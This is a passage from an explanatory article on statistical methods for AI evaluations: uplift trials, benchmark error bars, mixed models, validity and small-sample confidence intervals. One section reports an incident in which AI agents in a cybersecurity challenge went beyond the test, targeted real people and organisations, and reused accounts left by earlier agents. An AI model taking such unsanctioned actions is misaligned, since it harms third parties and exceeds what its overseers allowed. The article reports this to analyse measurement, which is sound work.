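n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 320 people per group (7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436).

With 76 per group, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √(0.176 / 76) = 0.048. Doubling the success rate adds 0.066, or 1.37 standard errors. A significant result requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, so chance would have to add another 0.59, which happens about 28% of the time. The trial used a one-sided test because the researchers were asking only whether AI helps. That raises the power from about 28% to about 39% and lowers the required size to about 250 per group. The researchers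 give the power as 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect.

When power is low, a non-significant result is almost uninformative on its own. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a two-sided test would have missed it 72% of the time. But we also know that fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, which would be surprising if AI were a great help. Greenland and colleagues warn against using power to interpret a result because doing so ignores what the study found.

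Mayo's approach uses the actual result. If we take the success rate without AI as 6.6% and the number of successful participants as nine, we can calculate how often more than four of the nine would have been in the AI group for various true effects:

| Claim about the success rate with AI | Severity |
|---|---|
| No higher than without AI | 0.51 |
| Less than 1.5 times as high | 0.75 |
| Less than 2 times as high | 0.88 |
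| Less than 3 times as high | 0.97 |

The trial is good evidence against a tripling and moderate evidence against a doubling, but it hardly tests the claim that AI gives no benefit. A Bayesian would reach a similar conclusion about the doubling, because the result is about 2.8 times as probable if AI has no effect as if AI doubles the success rate.

### What the Bayesian estimate adds

The pooled Bayesian model described earlier, which the researchers fitted after the trial, uses the results of all five tasks.

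| Analysis | What it estimates | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Not defined |
| Bayesian | Core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 | 78% |
| Bayesian | A "typical" new task | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | 85.5% |

The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The 1.42 is a prediction for a similar task that nobody in the trial attempted, so it shouldn't replace the result for the primary endpoint. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.

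The Bayesian analysis supports the claim that a modest benefit is more probable than none, provided that the five tasks are representative of other tasks and similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. The planned analysis makes neither assumption, and its risk of a false alarm was fixed in advance, but it uses only nine successes. A 78% or 85% probability of some benefit could reasonably be enough to justify preparing for AI-assisted misuse, but it does not show that the trial demonstrated a benefit, because both Bayesian intervals include zero and negative effects. Neither analysis can show how much later models would help.

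### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best one will find false effects more often than her stated error rate. Preregistration limits this by having researchers publicly record in advance which outcomes they will measure and which tests they will run. The researchers registered the laboratory trial before it began, and a detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

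The researchers had registered a test based on the normal distribution but switched to Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. They also lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study. Rubin (2025) argues that allowing such deviations raises a procedure's type I error rate by an unknown amount, because nobody can say which deviations would occur in other repetitions. This objection is weak against the change of test, because the researchers made that change before they could see which group was ahead, and Fisher's test controls its error rate for any total number of successes.

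The results for cell culture, one of the core tasks, need more caution. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers had planned both analyses, but excluding people after randomisation can make the groups differ in ways that chance doesn't explain. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

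After finding that few people finished the tasks, they also split them into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. Chance would almost never produce such a pattern in 22 independent results, but it could do so more easily here because the same people appear at every step and nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones. A few strong participants in one group could therefore affect many of the 22 comparisons.

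### When people choose what enters the experiment

Randomisation can't correct for what people leave out of an experiment. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem when it studied software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

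A survey alone would therefore have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Assigning tasks rather than developers to conditions also gave the study more statistical power, because the same developers worked under both conditions.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

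Both intervals include zero, but the effect could still have changed since the first study, so we have to compare the estimates directly. For the returning developers, the estimated effect moved by 37 percentage points. If the published intervals are 95% intervals and we treat the two studies as independent, this change has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change this large.

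The larger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful, and METR thinks its estimates understate the true speed-up.

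METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It also plans to use other kinds of evidence, although each has weaknesses. When it introduced a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and that data from ordinary use usually suffer from selection effects too.

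## What a benchmark score can be generalised to

METR's second experiment measured the effect of AI only on tasks that developers were willing to submit. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it also depends on what somebody chose to include. We can treat its score as a fact about a model's performance on these particular questions, or as an estimate of its performance on similar ones.

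A benchmark score needs different error bars depending on whether it describes a model's performance on those questions or estimates its performance on similar ones. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its score on these questions is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of its score on similar questions, 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%.

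The narrower reading is sometimes right. For example, a developer may only want to know whether an update blocks 50 known attacks. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and important unsolved problems in mathematics. But he argues that for most benchmarks, people want to know about the underlying ability. He therefore thinks the paper introducing Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for agents, was wrong to base its confidence intervals only on the variation between repeated runs.

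### Questions as a sample

The present debate starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The aim is to estimate the model's average score over that population. He writes the score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the random part of a single attempt. If the n questions are independent draws, the average score has the usual standard error, SE = √(Var(s)/n), which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for pass-or-fail questions with a share p of correct answers. A model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points. On 164 questions, the size of the programming benchmark HumanEval, the same score would have a standard error of 3.7 points.

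Miller recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, which few benchmark papers do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The assumption of random sampling is harder to defend than the formula. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of the benchmarks chose their questions purely at random, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. The error bar covers other questions that the same writers might have set. Adding more AIME questions would shrink it, but the score still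 wouldn't show how well the model handles larger numbers.

### Why repeated answers help only up to a limit

If a model answers each question K times and we average the answers, the variance of the overall score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

These are the two parts of the variance described earlier. Var(x) comes from differences between questions, and E(σ²) comes from randomness in the answers. Sampling several answers to each question shrinks only the E(σ²) term.

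Miller works through a case in which the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | Reduction in variance for similar questions | Standard error for similar questions | Standard error for these 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.0 | 4.1 |
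| 2 | 1/3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 2/3 | 2.9 | 0 |

Repeated runs of the model can make the error as small as we like if we only care about these 100 questions, but they can remove at most two-thirds of the variance if we want to generalise to other questions. Reducing the variance further requires more questions. The limit depends on how difficulty varies between questions. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, repeated runs could remove only 36% of the variance.

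If the answer is a single token, as in many multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can use the probability that the model gives to the correct token as its score. This removes the randomness of the answers in one pass. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce that randomness. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, a model at temperature 0 always gets right the questions it usually got right before, and always gets the rest wrong. Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, the standard error for 100 questions returns to 5 points, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

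### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several answers wrong, so the questions are not independent draws. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for surveys and experiments:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

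Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with four questions each, and a model gets all four right for half the passages and all four wrong for the rest. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points for 400 questions. The clustered formula gives 5 points, the same as for 100 independent questions.

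Miller compared the two formulas using results from Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. The last column of the table divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
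| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has far more questions than RACE-H but gives a less precise score, partly because it has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has about three.

Whether to cluster standard errors depends on what we want to generalise to. If we cared only about DROP's 588 passages, their selection would add no uncertainty. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample, and that correlation within groups does not by itself justify clustering. Clustered standard errors also need enough groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives false positives 8%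 to 12% of the time.

In safety experiments, the group is often a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, and calculates every statistic within each group before comparing groups. In one measurement, 195 labelled prompts form 75 groups.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The same problem arises when counting incidents. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. These actions came from 10 runs, so 8.2% of runs contained at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs affected because some runs contained several actions.

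AISI repeated the run, so the run is the unit of analysis. The rate is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4% by the Wilson method, which suits small counts. Counting the 19 actions as 19 separate runs would wrongly give an interval of about 10% to 23%.

Even the interval for runs is probably too narrow. It assumes independent runs, but some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The 8.2% also averages over models that behaved very differently:

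| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A different mix of models would have produced a different overall rate. The 122 runs covered only two simulated networks, so for a claim about cybersecurity tasks in general, they are closer to two observations than to 122. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

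### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Suppose A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 670. If they had taken different sets of 1,000 questions, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of 2.1 points and a p-value of 0.15. If they had taken the same set, with 100 questions that only A answered correctly and 70 that only B did, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points and the p-value to 0.02.

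Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions, so pairing usually helps. Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful, because it removes much of the variation in question difficulty and leaves mostly randomness in the answers. Wang estimates that for two models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

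Detecting a small difference between two models still requires a large test. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions, if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and randomness in their answers adds no variance.

Relying on significance alone can easily mislead, as Miller's main example shows. His fictional model Galleon beats Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but loses by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH result is significant, and Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is better. This conclusion is too strong, because the confidence intervals include leads for Dreadnought of up to 7.2 points on HumanEval and 6.1 on MGSM. If those two results are independent, combining them gives a p-value of about 0.03 for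 the hypothesis that the models are equally good on both benchmarks. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that each model is better at some things.

### Mixed models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give the two readings of a score separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a range of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions).

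NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The usual formula, √(Var(s)/n), gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it allows for chance in the choice of questions. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond could therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the results don't establish that it would do better on others like them.

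Keller and colleagues recommend a further tool, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A simple version for pass-or-fail answers is

log[pₘᵢ / (1 − pₘᵢ)] = aₘ + bᵢ, with bᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)

Here pₘᵢ is the probability that model m answers question i correctly, aₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. Statisticians call aₘ a fixed effect, because we want its value for each particular model, and bᵢ a random effect, because the questions represent a larger population of questions. HiBayES uses Bayesian models from the same family.

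To get generalised accuracy, an analyst has to average over questions. With aₘ = 2, a model answers a question of medium difficulty correctly 88% of the time. If σ is also 2, its average accuracy over all questions is about 78%, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it.

On the NIST data, GLMMs and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the GLMM intervals were narrower. GLMMs gain this precision by making more assumptions, such as that task difficulty is normally distributed. A benchmark made up mostly of tasks that a model always or never solves, like GAIA in the HiBayES example, would fit that assumption badly. Analysts can check such assumptions to some extent, and NIST notes that the checks can also expose flaws in a benchmark's design.

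The estimates for individual questions are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their results varied more from attempt to attempt on any one argument than on any one table problem.

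That difference matters for safety. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that a developer can work around an agent's failures if they always occur on the same identifiable tasks, but not if they occur on different tasks each time, even when the accuracy is the same.

### What statisticians object to

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They object that Miller derives special formulas for problems that standard statistical models already solve. His formulas also rely on a normal approximation that can fail when samples are small.

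In their example, three language models each attempt 25 programming tasks three times, and graders mark each answer incorrect, partly correct or correct. A mixed model can use all three grades without turning them into a percentage. It estimates that the odds of a better grade are 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1 (p = 0.156). A Bayesian version gives a 92.3% probability that Claude is better. The two results agree closely, since subtracting half the p-value from 1 gives 92.2%.

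Kuhn and Couch also treat their questions as a sample from a larger set, so they disagree with Miller about method but not about what a score estimates. Their statistical model gives each question one difficulty that applies to all three language models. If Claude is unusually good at certain questions, its three runs on each of them will be more alike than the statistical model assumes, and the confidence intervals will be too narrow for claims about new questions. Adding a separate random effect for each combination of language model and question would correct this.

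*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that when two language models answer the same questions, a standard analysis of variance gives the same test as Miller's paired formula. The broader framework is more useful for comparing more models. Six models make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level makes false alarms likely. In his simulations of four equally good models, which make six pairs, at least one false difference appeared 19% of the time.

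He then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before any correction, and three still did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0033. A mixed model gave one of those three a p-value of 0.0034, so its significance depends on which of two reasonable methods the analyst uses.

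A badly specified mixed model can also make the standard error larger than it needs to be. Mandujano Reyes first included an effect for the subject but not for the individual question, and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from Miller's formula. Miller's clustered formula also has the advantage of not requiring the correlation to be the same in every group. An analyst can reasonably use it for a simple comparison and a mixed model for partial credit, several graders or many language models, checking that the two agree where both apply.

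### Whether the test measures the right thing

A benchmark may measure something other than the property in its title, and error bars don't account for that possibility. Suppose a benchmark measures harmlessness by the share of openly dangerous requests that a model refuses. A model could refuse them all and still help someone who splits one of those requests into innocent-looking steps.

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They give harmlessness, from alignment research, as an example of a property with a contested definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same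 papers agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. But models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones leaked into their training data. Miller's standard error doesn't account for this, because questions a model has already seen are not a random sample of the questions it will meet. A claim that GSM8K measures logical reasoning in general would need further evidence, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

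Faulty answer keys cause a different error. The Princeton researchers found that in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, agents that confidently solved a task could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately on those that remained.

Researchers can test a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks. Its scores should correlate with those on tests of the same property (convergent validity) and less with those on tests of different properties (discriminant validity). As Kearns (2026) shows in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this is difficult for language models because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Scores on most benchmarks therefore rise together, and a statistical analysis that looks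 for a common ability may mostly recover model size. Kearns instead uses a statistical model that represents size separately from ability and allows for measurement error in each benchmark. On public leaderboard results, it was better than an existing method based on scaling laws at predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

A safety benchmark whose scores rise with model size may be measuring general ability. Comparing its scores for models of similar ability that are known from other evidence to behave differently would show whether the benchmark distinguishes between them.

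## Small test sets and which error bars hold up

Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. But many tests of advanced AI systems are small because good test items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost about $2 million to produce. MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning skills, has only 75 tasks, and AISI's simulated network attack produced ten results per checkpoint. With so few results, the choice of formula for the confidence interval can change the conclusion.

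### When the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of successes in n runs. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 0.02 to 0.58. For 0 successes in 10, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if ten runs had proved that the model can never succeed. The interval also has no width for 10 successes in 10. For 1 success in 10, it runs from −0.09 to 0.29, even though a success rate can't be negative.

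The fault lies in calculating the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. In 1927 the American statistician Edwin Wilson proposed an interval that avoids this. It contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

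[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.60. As a check on the lower end, a true rate of 0.108 implies a standard error of 0.098, so the observed 0.30 is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors above that rate.

The table compares four methods. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, and its coverage never falls below 95%. The last column gives the coverage for ten runs if the true success rate is 10%.

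| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 100 | Coverage (ten runs, true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0–0 | 0.02–0.58 | 0.21–0.39 | 65% |
| Wilson | 0–0.28 | 0.11–0.60 | 0.22–0.40 | 93% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.00–0.28 | 0.11–0.61 | 0.22–0.40 | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–0.31 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.21–0.40 | 99% |

A model with a 10% success rate fails all ten runs 35% of the time. When that happens, the normal interval contains only zero, so it misses the true rate. These cases account for nearly all of the normal interval's errors here. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the four intervals are almost the same.

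### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage (how often an interval contains the true success rate) in simulations, where that rate is known. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the whole experiment five times. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. A direct calculation gives coverage of about 77% for ten questions.

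The shortfall at 100 questions comes mostly from scores near 0% and 100%. The normal interval's coverage is about 94% when the true rate is 50%, which is close enough for most purposes, but only about 87% when the true rate is 2%. Researchers measuring how often a model misbehaves usually deal with rates near zero, so they have more reason to avoid the normal interval than researchers comparing models that get about half the questions right.

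For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both performed well at every test set size in their simulation, but the Bayesian interval was almost bound to, because the true rates were drawn from the same prior the analysis used. The interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for any data, so its average coverage under that prior must be 95%. When they drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation, which is a weaker result than 95% coverage.

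Fixed success rates are a harder test. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used rates from 2% to 98% to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. These are some of the results for pass-or-fail scores:

| Method | Average coverage | Worst case | Coverage with 15 items | Coverage with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
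| Normal approximation | 83% | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 83% | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| Wilson | 95% | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% | 81% | 97% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The evalstats package uses the Wilson interval by default for a single pass-or-fail score. The Bayesian interval is just as good on average but does worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 2%, one success in ten runs gives a Bayesian interval that starts at 2.3% and so excludes the true rate. The package does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyse AISI's ten attempts.

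### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To use it on ten results, a researcher draws ten of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the average. She repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. The method is popular because it works for almost any statistic and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

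The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population, which is often untrue of a small sample. If all ten runs succeeded, every resample also contains ten successes and the interval has no width. More resampling can't help, because it adds no new results. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant that adds random noise to the resamples, worked for scores on a scale, although its intervals were wider than necessary.

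This advice is a little stronger than the evidence supports. When Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rose from 86% with 15 items to 94% with 50 and 95% with 100. His synthetic data included many extreme success rates, which are the hardest cases. The bootstrap is clearly unsuitable for 15 or 30 items. It may do little harm with 80 items and mid-range scores, but the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate.

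### Why Bayesian and frequentist intervals nearly agree

The 95% Wilson interval for k successes in n runs is centred on (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), as if about two successes and two failures had been added to the data. With a uniform prior, the mean of the Beta posterior is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if one of each had been added. Both methods pull extreme results towards one half, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width at 0 or 10 successes out of 10. The shape of both intervals also comes from the same binomial likelihood.

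Even the Clopper–Pearson interval has a Bayesian form. For 3 successes in 10, the Bayesian method takes both ends of the interval from the Beta(4, 8) distribution. Clopper–Pearson takes the lower end from Beta(3, 8) and the upper end from Beta(4, 7). Its intervals are wider because it is as if each end had its own prior, which moves that end outwards.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a similar result that Patricia Altham proved in 1969 for Fisher's exact test. It explains why the two methods disagreed in the comparison of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints. Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.185, while the Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gave a 0.10 probability that the earlier checkpoint was better. If the priors favour the earlier checkpoint as strongly as possible, the Bayesian probability rises to 0.185.

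The agreement depends on the flat prior. With the sceptical prior used earlier, the interval for 3 successes in 10 was 0.06 to 0.40, and no standard frequentist interval is close to that. A flat prior is reasonable for reporting a result to readers with different views, but it ignores what the researcher knew before the test.

### Comparing two models on a short test

The normal interval has the same weakness with paired results. Suppose two models attempt the same 20 tasks. Model A solves four tasks that model B fails, and model B solves no task that model A fails. The normal interval for the difference in success rates is 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, all four of these tasks would favor the same model 12.5% of the time.

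The Bonett–Price interval corrects this by adding one imaginary task that only A solves and one that only B solves. The estimated difference becomes (5 − 1)/22 = 0.18, and the wider interval runs from −0.02 to 0.39. If the two models had agreed on every task, the normal interval would have had zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval would have run from −0.13 to 0.13.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian method for paired results, which estimates both success rates and the correlation between the models. It had close to the right coverage in their simulations, while the non-Bayesian methods they tried did badly with few questions. They did not test the Bonett–Price interval. Arawjo tested both and prefers Bonett–Price:

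| | Bonett–Price | Bayesian paired method |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst case | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives when the models are equal | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20% | 24% |

The Bonett–Price interval is safer in the worst case and much faster to calculate. The Bayesian method detects slightly more real differences, and its false positive rate is still well under 5%. On real benchmark data, the two performed almost identically. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, where the ordinary paired formula becomes more reliable anyway.

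Grouped questions remain the hardest case. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the simple and the clustered normal formulas gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Wilson intervals also failed, because they assume independent questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage, but the data were simulated from that same model. A researcher with eight groups of real questions can't be sure the model fits them well, and should at least check how much the interval changes under different priors for the variation between groups.

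### Many comparisons

A test with a 5% false positive rate becomes unreliable when researchers run it many times and report what they find. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

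Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds at least as many real differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four tests give 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every test, so only the first result is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The thresholds can rise because each rejection either removes a false null hypothesis from the list or is already a false positive, which a stricter threshold for the remaining tests could not undo.

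Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to a 2024 table from the paper on Meta's Llama 3 models. The table gives nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The nine models form 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) were not significant.

This doesn't show that the neighbouring models were equally good. By a normal approximation, the three uncorrected p-values are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each gap would be significant on its own. After the other 33 pairs pass as significant, Holm's method multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by three, giving about 0.052. Chandrahas reports 0.065 from a test based on random shuffling. All three gaps get the same corrected value because Holm's method never gives a larger p-value a smaller corrected one.

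The test also treated the models as if they had answered different questions, because the table contained only total scores. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper limit. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, in the middle of the range Anthropic has reported for frontier models, a paired test would find all three gaps significant even after Holm's correction. Publishing the results for each question would allow readers to run that test with the actual correlation.

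Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the power to detect real differences much more on a small test. Arawjo compared eight prompts on a classification task, which makes 28 pairs. With 20 items, picking the highest-scoring prompt gave the wrong one 43% of the time. Corrected intervals avoided false claims but ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 items, they ruled it out in 97%. The choice of correction mattered far less in his wider simulations, where the chance of showing that the best model beat all the others on pass-or-fail data was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 22.8% with the best alternatives.

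### AI models as graders

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists several known biases of such graders, which tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, to longer answers and to certain styles. Researchers usually check a grader by measuring how well it agrees with people on a sample of answers. If agreement is high, they often treat the grader's scores as though people had given them.

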